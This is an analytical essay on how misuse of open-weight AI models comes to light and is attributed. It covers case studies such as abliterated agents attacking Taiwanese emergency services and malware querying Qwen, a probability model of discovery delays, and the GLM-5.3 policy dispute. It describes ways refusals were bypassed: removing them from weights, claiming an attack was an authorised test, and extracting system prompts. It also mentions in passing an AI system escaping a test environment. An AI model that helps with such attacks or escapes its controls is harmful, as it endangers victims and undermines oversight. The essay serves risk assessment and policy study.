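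A hosted model's logs also can't be used to estimate open-weight misuse that depends on having the weights. Customers of a hosted model usually can't edit its weights to remove refusals, train it on a private collection of exploits without the provider's knowledge, or run it for weeks without account limits. If the open-weight model has an ability that the hosted model lacks, the hosted model's logs can't contain successful uses of that ability.

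Logs of blocked requests may be more useful as a source of test questions than as evidence of how people use open-weight models. A hosted provider that blocks a request learns what the user wanted, but not whether an open-weight model would have given a useful answer. An open-weight developer could find out before publishing the weights by trying similar requests on a version of its model with the refusals removed. It would not have to assume that hosted and private users behave alike. But other companies would need to share details of the requests they block, and so far they have mostly published selected cases.

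## How misuse of open-weight models has come to light

Investigators have traced some real misuse to open-weight models without usage logs. In most of the cases below, the people responsible were discovered because they described their work where others could read it or failed to secure their own computers. The incidents mostly revealed who was using the models and for what, but revealed very little about abilities that earlier testing had missed.

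### Users who described their own work

The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came out in August 2022. By June 2023, researchers at Stanford and the child-protection charity Thorn had reported that offenders were using it to make sexual images of children. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, published a study of one dark-web forum. Its analysts found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted there within a month. They examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal in Britain.

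Forum members discussed their tools and shared advice, so analysts could see that Stable Diffusion was popular without tracing each image to a model. Analysts can identify commonly used tools from such discussions, but not the model that made a particular image.

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained links to real abuse images. The company Runway removed version 1.5 of the model from Hugging Face in August 2024.

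Stable Diffusion's developers knew it could produce sexual images, because they had supplied a filter to block them. Users could switch the filter off, and some also trained the model further on pictures of particular children, which gave their copies abilities the original did not have. The forum study therefore revealed the scale of a foreseeable misuse rather than an unexpected ability.

Reuters learned from academic papers that Chinese researchers had adapted an open-weight model for military use. In June 2024, six researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and trained further on about 100,000 military dialogues. The researchers named Llama themselves, so Reuters could identify the model without forensic evidence.

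Reuters published its report in November 2024, about five months after the paper appeared, but could not confirm how well ChatBIT worked. Meta said its terms prohibited military use, but it could not take the model back. Within days, the company announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. People already knew that language models could answer questions and summarise information, so the report revealed who was using Llama and for what purpose.

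Criminals also discuss new models soon after release. Nine days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were explaining how easily they could get around its refusals. Some had persuaded the model to describe how to bypass its own limits. Others simply told it they wanted to protect their company from attacks.

These forum posts are early evidence of what people intended to do, but not of successful attacks. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described them to Axios, also said that much of the AI-generated malware that researchers had seen was not very good.

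### Evidence inside malware and criminal chatbots

In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware that queried an open-weight model for instructions while running. The attackers had emailed the malware to government officials. CERT-UA named the program LAMEHUG and linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

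The malware contained written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting information about the computer and copying documents. It sent these to a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on Hugging Face, and the model turned them into Windows commands. The model's weights had been public since November 2024.

CERT-UA could identify the model because the malware had to specify which one to call. If the attackers had generated the commands beforehand on their own computer, the malware would have contained only the commands, with no sign of where they came from. CERT-UA published technical details that other organisations could use to look for the malware. Any competent programmer could have written the commands the model generated, and Alibaba had advertised the model for writing code.

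Criminals also sell access to chatbots that they present as their own creations. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold under the name WormGPT. Its researchers got the chatbots to reveal their system prompts, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. One chatbot's prompt referred to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and included details of Mixtral's design. The other chatbot ran on xAI's hosted model Grok.

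Mixtral's weights became public in December 2023, and the seller advertised the chatbot in October 2024. The chatbot's instructions were to ignore Mixtral's usual behaviour, so the product seems to have been largely an existing model with weakened refusals. A seller can put a false model name in such instructions, but the technical details make it more credible that the model was Mixtral.

Casper and colleagues also cite research that found open-weight variants trained specifically for malicious tasks. Finding such a product shows that someone thought it would sell. To find out whether it gave criminals a new ability, a researcher would have to compare it with the original model, preferably after removing the original's refusals.

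### Attackers who left their servers open

The most detailed case of 2026 involved emergency services in Taiwan. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November, describes a hacker who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis found the hacker's server, which at first looked like a badly configured development machine. It held more than 90,000 files, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The files included the agents' conversations, the hacker's command history and data from victims.

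The conversations showed which models had helped. Commercial models would build some of the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several replied with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-source models also refused, and their replies included lectures on cyber law.

The hacker then ran abliterated models, which don't refuse, locally. Acronis doesn't name the models they were made from in its summary, but abliterating a model requires access to its weights. Investigators can therefore know that an attack used open weights without knowing which developer published them.

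The local models were less effective than the commercial ones and often made mistakes. The hacker had told the agents to work without asking for help, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it as outside their task. Even so, the agents entered systems or collected data at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand.

In Taipei, the attackers took fire and ambulance dispatch records covering seven districts, including the times and street-level locations of incidents. They entered one supplier's database with its default password. At three Thai universities, they used SQL injection, a well-known technique that hides database commands in the text sent to a website.

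Taiwanese police were already investigating an unregistered funeral business involved in the same operation. On 2 September, they had arrested the man who ran it, who allegedly told bereaved families that the authorities had sent him. The case surfaced because of a violent clash with a family that month, as 詹 reported in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (2026).

To find out how an undertaker learned of accidents so quickly, investigators compared abnormal connections to the emergency systems with records of internet use, according to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026). This led them to three suspected hackers. Police carried out searches between 10 and 13 November and seized computers and phones. A court then ordered two of the three held in custody.

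The investigators say the group had used AI agents against fire services since April and sold details of cardiac arrests to undertakers, who could then reach the families first. 張 (2026) reports in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* that Taoyuan's fire department changed its security after a warning.

Acronis had 90,000 of the attacker's own files, but they gave an incomplete picture of the operation. Acronis was highly confident that the attacker was one person and could only presume that the motive was money. The police arrested three suspected hackers and found a buyer. They also say the group broke into systems at the National Fire Agency, where Acronis had not confirmed any access.

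Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker because an AI agent made a mistake. The attacker, based in Zhuhai, China, sent instructions through the messaging app Telegram to an agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. After one instruction, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. This exposed the attacker's target lists, attack programs and passwords for AI services, along with records of the agent's work.

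The attacker had been careful elsewhere, emptying folders after use and turning off local storage of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent. Unit 42 points out that the agent left evidence that would not have existed if the attacker had done everything by hand.

In one recorded session, from 7 May 2026, the agent looked for installations of Langflow, a program for building AI applications, found one vulnerable version and failed to break in. It then searched for a more promising flaw and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It found three vulnerable installations but could not attack them without logging in. The attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but did so by hand.

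DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, but this attacker used the company's own API, so DeepSeek could have kept records of the requests. The attacker had also tried OpenAI's models, whose safeguards blocked some requests. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity without needing the exposed server, and it had disabled an account that it linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

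The case is evidence about how investigators identify a model, but not about private use of downloaded weights. The same distinction matters for other attacks that investigators attribute to DeepSeek models, because the name of a model family doesn't by itself show whether an attacker downloaded the weights or paid for access. For example, Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that Malbear Labs found a DeepSeek agent whose user had bypassed its refusals.

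### What the incidents revealed about the models

The table compares the six cases for which the identification of the model is clearest.

| Model and use | Weights published | Earliest known misuse | Who found it | How they identified the model | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, abuse images | August 2022 | By June 2023 | Child-protection researchers | Offenders discussed their tools | The scale of a foreseeable misuse |
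| Llama, Chinese military tool | 2023 | June 2024, in a paper | Reuters | The paper named it | The user and purpose |
| Mixtral, criminal chatbot | December 2023 | October 2024 | Cato Networks | Hidden instructions | A product based on known abilities |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, malware | November 2024 | July 2025 | CERT-UA | Its name in the code | A new way to use a known ability |
| Abliterated models, attacks on emergency services | Not dated here | April 2026 | Acronis, with a separate police investigation | Conversations on the attacker's server | How one group combined known techniques |
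| DeepSeek, automated hacking | Version not given | May 2026 | Unit 42 | Settings and logs on the attacker's server | An automated process, though its attacks failed |

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a catastrophic capability that testing before release missed. The harm in some was serious, especially to the children in the images, but it came from abilities the developers knew about or could easily have foreseen. In the others, the models wrote ordinary code, answered questions or applied published hacking methods.

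The BOSSAI attacks come closest to showing what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals, but the local models were weaker than the hosted ones that had refused to help. If a developer had already measured the original model's hacking ability with its refusals removed, the incident would probably not have changed that estimate much, though it would have shown that someone was willing to use a mediocre model because it did not refuse.

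An incident could reveal an ability that the developer had not reported, for example if a criminal used the model to find an unknown flaw and break into a bank. But the attacker's files wouldn't contain the developer's unpublished test results, so they couldn't show whether testing had missed the ability or found it.

Criminals are also poor testers of a model's capabilities, because they have little reason to find its limits when default passwords and published attack programs still work. If an attack is unusually skilful and leaves no trace of a model, investigators may reasonably attribute it to a talented human. They are therefore most likely to identify AI misuse when the attacker used AI carelessly, so known cases over-represent unsophisticated attackers.

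### What attribution depends on

Investigators have to establish separately who misused a model, which model it was and what it contributed, and evidence for one may be useless for the others. The Taiwanese police found their suspects through connection records and the undertaker. The connection records could show that someone had entered a fire department's system, but probably not which model had generated the commands.

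Files on the attacker's computer are usually the best evidence about the model. Talos, Cisco's threat research team, collected many logs of criminals' AI conversations from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Most of these tools use hosted models, but an agent that runs a model locally may also save its conversations. In one case, Talos found no conversations but recovered standing instructions that the attacker had written for the AI. They were partly in French, which helped Talos judge with medium confidence that the attacker spoke French.

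When police seize a computer, they may also find the model's weights on it. An ancestry test can then compare the file with published models, even if the owner has renamed it. An investigator with only the stolen data or the malware can't run that test. A suspect who deletes the weights and logs before the police arrive would remove most of this evidence, and someone who rents a computer under a false name can abandon it.

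Misuse of a hosted model can leave records with the host, unlike misuse of a private copy. LAMEHUG called Qwen through Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could see the requests and block the accounts involved. An attacker can avoid this by taking over a stranger's server. Zenity Labs set up decoy model servers and caught three operators using them between March and May 2026. Two had connected the decoys to automated programs that test whether systems can be broken into. The third was running an agent instructed not to refuse requests.

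These decoys recorded more purposeful activity than the four decoy servers that received only 19 harmful prompts in the summer of 2026. Three operators are too few to estimate how common such attacks are, but they show that some people use strangers' models for hacking tools.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who used an agent to automatically take over exposed models and use them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The requests will look as if they came from the hijacked server's owner, so an investigator who traced them no further would identify the correct model but blame the owner. The owner may also have useful logs.

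Sometimes the evidence identifies the agent software but not the model. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers used AI agents against government agencies in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). According to an analysis by the company Dream Security, described in Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records over four days.

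The attacker had built the system from two open-source programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Tenable does not name the model that made the decisions. Open-source agent software can use either a hosted model or downloaded weights, so this case should not be counted as misuse of an open-weight model. The operator had told the agents that the attack was an authorised security test, but this does not show which kind of model was used, because an attacker might need that story to persuade either a hosted model or an unmodified open-weight one.

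The attacker's identity was also uncertain. Dream Security had examined 160 megabytes of files and found internal notes in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. When Tenable wrote, no second company had confirmed a link to the Chinese state. Tenable thought a contractor or patriotic hacker slightly more likely than a direct state operation, and also considered whether someone had planted the clues.

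Shared software makes it harder to judge whether the same person or the same model was responsible for two attacks. Tenable found that unrelated attackers who used the same free tools had similar methods and levels of skill. Two attacks may therefore look alike only because the attackers used the same software.

Finding a model on an attacker's computer also doesn't show that it caused the harm. In the Zhuhai case, session logs showed that the DeepSeek agent had failed and that the attacker had carried out the successful attacks manually. An investigator who found only the agent's settings and the stolen data might have credited those attacks to DeepSeek and overestimated how dangerous the model was.

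### Incident databases

Researchers who want to study more than single cases often use collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 and is now run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone. Most of these reports are news articles. Editors check them, group those about the same event and record who allegedly developed the system, who used it and who suffered harm.

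The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. The monitor's software searches news coverage for events involving AI, sorts them by type and groups related articles. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one could plausibly do so. The monitor can cover far more articles than human editors could read, but it depends on software to determine what happened.

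Both collections are useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm. They are much less useful for estimating how often people misuse open-weight models, because an entry can only be as specific as the reporting behind it.

Whether a reader learns that AI was used in the attacks on Taiwan's emergency services can depend on which article they read. The Hacker News reports that the attacker relied on local models without safeguards. 張's article mentions AI agents but names no model. 報新聞 describes the hacking, the undertaker and the arrests but doesn't mention AI, so someone who read only that article would have no reason to add the case to an AI database.

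The articles also disagree about the number of hackers and emphasise different victims, so software could easily record the case as two incidents, one in Taipei and one in Taoyuan. A database that relied mainly on English-language news might record the technical findings in early November but never connect them with the funeral trade.

Counting the entries that name an open-weight model would therefore mostly measure how often journalists learned the name. Hosted models are easier to identify because their providers publish reports about misuse of their own products. Suppose there were 100 incidents with hosted models and 100 with open-weight models. If reporters could name the model in half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, a database would contain 50 named hosted cases and 10 named open-weight cases. A reader might conclude that hosted models caused five times as much harm,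 even though both groups had the same number of incidents.

Derivative models also make cases harder to classify. If a criminal uses a modified Llama model, an editor could list the developer as Meta, the person who modified the model, or both. A search for Meta would miss the case if the editor listed only the person who modified it. Listing Meta might make the company appear responsible for an ability that someone else added.

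Reporters also favour events that are new or dramatic. The first malware to call a language model got wide attention, but they have little reason to write about the hundredth, so a fall in the number of articles could mean that the practice has become normal. Fraud victims who never learn that a model wrote the messages they received won't appear in news reports either, however many there are.

Security companies' collections of incidents have different biases. Tenable counted seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including both deliberate attacks and an AI system's escape from a test environment. That scope makes sense for a company advising customers on all the ways an AI agent could threaten them, but the total would be misleading as a count of criminal misuse. Tenable, Acronis and Palo Alto Networks also sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise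 alarming attacks, though Acronis and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 both reported the attackers' failures in detail.

Better entries would record how investigators identified the model, whether it ran privately or on a hosted service, what it contributed to the harm, and which of these the evidence left unknown. Researchers could then separate the BOSSAI attacks, which used local models of uncertain origin, from the Zhuhai case, in which the attacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own servers. Misuse that nobody noticed would still go uncounted, but researchers could more easily check whether a reported incident involved an ability that the developer had tested.

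## How long discovery takes and what silence shows

Investigators can describe the incidents they traced, but they can't tell how many others they missed. The number they missed affects how long a missed capability stays hidden and how much a lack of reports should reassure anyone. The simple probability model below helps show why. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones for any open-weight model.

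### A model of the wait

Suppose a published model has a missed capability and people use it dangerously at random times, *λ* times a month on average. For each use, there is a probability *q* that someone notices it, traces it to the model and makes it known. Known cases then occur *λq* times a month on average, and the average wait for the first one is

*1 / (λq)* months.

By then, people will have used the model dangerously 1/*q* times on average, including the known case. That average doesn't depend on how often people misuse the model. If misuse doubles, the first known case comes, on average, in half the time but after the same number of dangerous uses.

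Researchers may find the capability before any misuse comes to light. Let *r* be the average rate at which they do so, where *r* = 0.5 a month means that research alone would take two months on average. The wait then falls to

*1 / (λq + r)* months,

with *λ / (λq + r)* dangerous uses by that time. The table assumes ten dangerous uses a month.

| Chance that a use becomes known and traced (*q*) | Research rate a month (*r*) | Average wait | Average dangerous uses by then |
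|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 months | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 months | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 months | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | About 1.7 months | About 17 |

The first two rows could describe a hosted model whose provider searches its usage logs well and publishes what it finds. Research hardly changes the result in those rows. The last row is closer to an open-weight model that people run privately, and in that row researchers make the discovery first about 83% of the time.

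Research also matters a lot when misuse is rare. If someone uses the capability only once every ten months on average, the first known case takes 20 months even with *q* = 0.5. Adding research at the same rate as before cuts the time to discovery to 1.8 months, and researchers will usually find the capability before anyone misuses it. This is important for capabilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, where a single use could be catastrophic.

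*q* could be 0.01 even if criminals aren't especially careful. Suppose victims or investigators notice 30% of dangerous uses, trace 10% of those to a model and publish a third of the cases they trace. Then *q* is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.01.

Waits would vary widely around these averages. When the average is ten months, half the waits end within seven months, one in ten ends within about a month, and one in 20 lasts more than two and a half years. One quick discovery is therefore weak evidence of how soon the next will come.

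### Delays, growth and uneven attention

In the model, a case becomes public as soon as someone traces it. If investigation and reporting take another three months, the wait with *q* = 0.5 and no research rises from 0.2 months to 3.2, and the number of dangerous uses rises from 2 to 32. With *q* = 0.01, the number of uses rises from 100 to 130. Good detection helps much less if the people who know about a case take months to report it. In Taiwan, Acronis's report on the hacker's server came about seven months after the date investigators give for the first AI-assisted attacks on fire services.

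Misuse may also grow as people learn what a model can do. Suppose it starts at one use a month and doubles every month. If *q* = 0.01, the first known case still comes after an average of 100 uses. The hundredth use happens after about six months, when people are misusing the model about 70 times a month. A three-month reporting lag at that point allows roughly 700 more uses, compared with 30 at a constant ten a month.

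Research doesn't proceed at a steady rate either, because evaluators concentrate on famous models. Suppose ten open-weight models each have a missed capability, ten dangerous uses a month and *q* = 0.01. If researchers divide their effort evenly, so that *r* is 0.1 for each model, the average wait is five months. If they spend all of it on the best-known model, the wait falls to about 0.9 months for that model but rises to ten months for the other nine. The average across all ten is then 9.1 months. Concentrating on one model may still be sensible if it is much more capable than the others or accounts for most of the misuse.

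Researchers' attention to a model also fades after release. If they work at *r* = 0.5 for three months and then move on, there is a 17% chance that nobody has found the capability by then. If nobody has, the expected wait is another ten months. Outside evaluators took between nine days and about a month to show GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but *r* may be close to zero for an ability that no test measures or a derivative model that nobody has thought to examine.

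Users differ in how likely they are to get caught. If half of all dangerous uses are by careless users and have a 2% chance of becoming known, and the other half have no chance, the average is still 1%. The first known case still takes ten months, but every known case will involve a careless user.

One known case may not convince people that a model is dangerous. If they require three independent cases, the average wait triples, to 30 months and 300 uses with *q* = 0.01. But *q* may rise after the first case, because investigators then know what to look for, as they did after CERT-UA published details of LAMEHUG.

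### What a quiet month shows

In the model, the chance that no case becomes known during *t* months is

*e^(−λqt)*

With ten dangerous uses a month, the chance of a silent month is about 0.7% if *q* = 0.5 and about 90% if *q* = 0.01.

Suppose someone starts with even odds between two possibilities, that people are using a model dangerously ten times a month or that they aren't doing so at all. Silence is certain if there is no misuse. After one silent month, Bayes' rule gives the probability of ten uses a month as

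*e^(−10q) / (1 + e^(−10q))*

This is less than 1% if *q* = 0.5, so the silence is strong evidence that the model is not being misused at that rate. If *q* = 0.01, the probability falls only from 50% to about 48%. It would take more than 29 months of silence to bring it down to 5%.

In practice, nobody knows *q* either. Someone who thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01 should conclude after a silent month that the chance of ten uses a month is about 31%. If the misuse is happening, *q* is almost certainly 0.01. Silence shows that *λq*, the rate of known cases, is probably low, but even a longer silence can't show whether that is because there is little misuse or because people rarely notice it.

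A test can provide stronger evidence than silence. If a test would find the capability 80% of the time when the model had it and would never raise a false alarm, a single negative result would lower the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 17%. With *q* = 0.01, it would take 16 months without a reported incident to lower it as much. It is therefore much more reassuring when several groups have looked hard and found nothing than when no one has reported any harm, even though both leave the public record empty.

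### Zero cases out of how many?

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a record with no bad events. If *n* independent trials produce no event, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of an event in each trial is below 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

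A provider that hosts a model can apply this rule to its usage logs. If staff or classifiers check a random sample of three million conversations and find no successful request for help with a weapon, the true rate is probably below three in three million, or one in a million, provided the checks are reliable.

Reports about open-weight models have no such denominator, because nobody checks what happens after each download. The calculation works for the drug trial because doctors examined all 3,000 patients, including those who had no reaction. If a model has three million downloads and no known misuse, dividing three by three million doesn't show that fewer than one download in a million leads to harm.

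If *q* is known, the rule can give a limit on the total number of dangerous uses. When there are no known cases, the expected number of known cases is probably below three, so the expected number of dangerous uses over the same period is probably below 3/*q*. That limit is six if *q* = 0.5 and 300 if *q* = 0.01. Neither figure gives the risk per user, because the number of users is still unknown.

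### How often doctors report side effects

Drug safety is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured something like *q*. Trials before approval typically involve a few thousand people, too few to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also rely on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected reactions afterwards. Researchers can estimate how many reactions go unreported by examining a group of patients closely and comparing the reactions they find with the reports regulators received.

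Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. That corresponds to a *q* of about 0.06, with a range of 0.02 to 0.18. In the model with ten dangerous uses a month and no outside research, a *q* of 0.06 gives a wait of about 1.7 months and 17 uses. A *q* of 0.18 gives about two weeks and about six uses, and a *q* of 0.02 gives five months and 50 uses.

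Drug reactions are in some ways much easier to trace than misuse of a model. The patient and the doctor both have a reason to find the cause, and the doctor usually knows which drugs the patient takes. Someone who misuses a model wants to hide it, and the victim may not know that a model was involved, so 0.06 could be too high for private use of open-weight models.

Severe harms may be more likely to be reported, since investigators will spend far more time on a hospital that loses its computers than a doctor spends on a rash. But in several of the hospital studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the median share of more serious drug reactions that went unreported was still 95%.

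Drug regulators also have the advantage of knowing roughly how many people take a drug, from prescription and sales records, so they can judge whether 50 reports are a lot. And they know how often a heart attack or a liver problem occurs among people who don't take it. Someone who investigates AI misuse would need a similar baseline to tell whether an attack happened because of a model or would have happened anyway.

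### How long software flaws stay hidden

Zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's maker does not, offer a different check. The attacker can use the flaw repeatedly, and the maker may learn of it only when someone traces an attack or finds the flaw independently. The lifetime of a zero-day therefore depends on both misuse and research, as does the wait of 1/(*λq* + *r*).

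Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The flaws remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after the exploits' owners found them. A quarter became public within a year and a half, but another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. The 6.9-year average corresponds to a combined discovery rate of about 0.012 a month. At that rate, people using such a flaw ten times a month could use it about 830 times before it became public.

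That figure is probably too pessimistic for dangerous capabilities in AI models. The exploits came from skilled specialists who had good reason to choose flaws others would overlook. A capability such as writing exploits also appears across many tasks, so a tester doesn't have to find one faulty line among millions.

Recent discoveries confirm that public access to something doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it properly. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) describes a flaw in GitLab, a widely used program for managing code. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years and could let an attacker with no account run programs on a company's own GitLab server. We can't tell from one old flaw how long flaws usually last, because the oldest ones get the most news coverage.

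In another case that month, someone had found the problem but nobody had recognised its importance. PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, had two flaws that let attackers run their own code on a server. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a security audit had identified one of them in 2024. The maintainers put it aside because they had more pressing problems, couldn't agree on a fix and didn't know how anyone would exploit it. Two years later, security teams using AI built working exploits. Similarly, a weak test of an AI model could show traces of a dangerous ability, and people could overlook their importance because nobody thought a user could turn that ability into real harm.

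AI is also changing the lifetimes that Ablon and Bogart measured. A search that once took a specialist weeks may now take a model hours, which raises *r* for software flaws. It doesn't necessarily raise *r* for dangerous capabilities in models, because using a model to find a browser flaw is different from establishing the most a model can do.

Neither field gives a value of *q* for open-weight models. But if doctors report only about 6% of reactions among patients who want help, it would be surprising if investigators could trace half of what people do with a model on their own computers. A value of a few per cent or less is more plausible for quiet misuse, and a higher value for attacks that cause obvious damage.

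### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In autumn 2026, a public argument about open-weight models was mainly about how to interpret silence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, had criticised alarm about open-weight models since at least April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. But he accepted that month, in his Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that an open-weight model with Mythos's abilities would be a harder case than earlier ones, because the danger to computer systems was less hypothetical than the risks people had feared from GPT-4.

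GLM-5.3 came close to that level. On 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published its weights, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected such a leak to cause more security incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than suddenly raising the risk. He thought that people who warned of disaster had made a falsifiable prediction, and that the evidence so far was against it.

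Two weeks later, a wave of serious software flaws became public, which some people called "Black October". The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that the two PHP flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready, which led to an emergency release. Silcock writes that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the patch came out on 21 October, and that organisations including the Wikimedia Foundation and parts of the British government were affected. On 25 October, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) whether they had been wrong and what would change their minds.

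In his reply five days later, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have defined "fine", which understated an expensive and difficult period for people who had not expected one. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

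The best argument for Lambert's original view is that large harms are hard to hide, and his opponents had warned of large harms. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. If hospitals and power companies were failing across a country, people would notice within hours, even if no one could name the model responsible. Noticing the damage is enough to test the claim that open weights would cause visible disruption on a new scale.

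The model partly supports this. If GLM-5.3 had been causing an average of five disasters a month and people noticed nine in ten of them, the chance of seeing none in the 39 days to 6 October would have been about 0.3%. The absence of observed disasters was therefore strong evidence against that rate. But if it caused an average of one disaster a year, with the same share noticed, the chance would have been about 91%. Many people would consider even that rate intolerable, and 39 days without an observed disaster provided almost no evidence against it.

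Opponents of open release could also point out that attackers need time. A group that downloaded GLM-5.3 in September might have needed weeks to build its tools and choose targets, and investigators would then have needed time to find it. If the two together usually take more than 39 days, a lack of reports by 6 October was almost guaranteed, however much misuse was under way. Spies and thieves gain the most by staying unnoticed even longer, so the most damaging data theft might be the last to become known.

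Epoch AI had also shown directly that GLM-5.3 could turn public fixes into working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an exploit is only one step, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page. He is right, but criminals have been doing that for decades, while working exploits used to be scarce.

Earlier, in June, the security writer Tom Uren argued against relying on restrictions. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), he read a warning from the Five Eyes agencies, the cybersecurity authorities of five English-speaking allies, as an admission that governments could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. He agreed, because open-weight models were catching up. On this view, the right response is to fix software faster without waiting for proof of harm.

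Lambert's argument became harder to assess as it spread. Blanco (2026) retold it in *GLM-5.3*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog, as the absence of any serious attack publicly attributed to the model. That is much less reassuring than the absence of serious attacks, because an attack can be widely known for months before anyone works out which model the attacker used, and often nobody does.

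The October disclosures don't settle the dispute either. The two teams that found the PHP flaws were security researchers looking for flaws to fix, and Silcock reports that they used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models. Their work shows that current AI can find serious flaws in software that nearly everyone depends on. That makes it more plausible that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could do something similar, but the disclosures don't show that anyone has.

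The people who exploited the PHP flaws before the patch may have used an open-weight model, a hosted one or no model at all. The PHP Foundation blamed one company for releasing a video of the exploit and another for publishing fixes six hours early, and either release could have given attackers a head start. Silcock, who says he is not a security expert, cites critics who think some of the alarm was exaggerated because AI-written exploits often rely on unrealistic assumptions.

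Rising counts of software flaws are just as ambiguous. *Security Stagflation*, from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes a forecast of about 66,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026, revised upwards after the actual number ran 46% above the February forecast. The forecasters gave AI-assisted discovery as one cause, but they also pointed to a more than fivefold rise in security notices on GitHub and to an organisation working through a backlog of uncatalogued flaws. Some of the increase therefore reflects better records of existing flaws. In the model's terms, *q* has risen, so a higher count doesn't show how much *λ* has risen.

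Lambert mentions another possible sign of harm, the suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, reported on 29 October. He treats it with caution because the industry has a long history of large thefts. His caution is reasonable, but that history also makes it easy to mistake an AI-assisted attack for an ordinary theft. If open-weight models raised the number of such thefts from 10 to 12 a year, nobody could detect the increase from one year's figures.

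Both sides would have had a better argument if they had agreed in April on what size of loss to count, over what period, and how to treat attacks in which the model remained unidentified. Without that agreement, one side can always say that the disaster hasn't come yet, and the other can call almost any disruption manageable.

### A plan to monitor before restricting

The US government had faced the same problem two years earlier. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, decided against recommending immediate limits on open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act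 if the risks grew.

For each risk, officials would choose indicators and set a threshold for each. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider responses such as limiting access to the weights or strengthening defences elsewhere. The indicators could be technical, such as a model's ability to act on other computer systems, or social, such as how widely people use it. NTIA wanted to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology.

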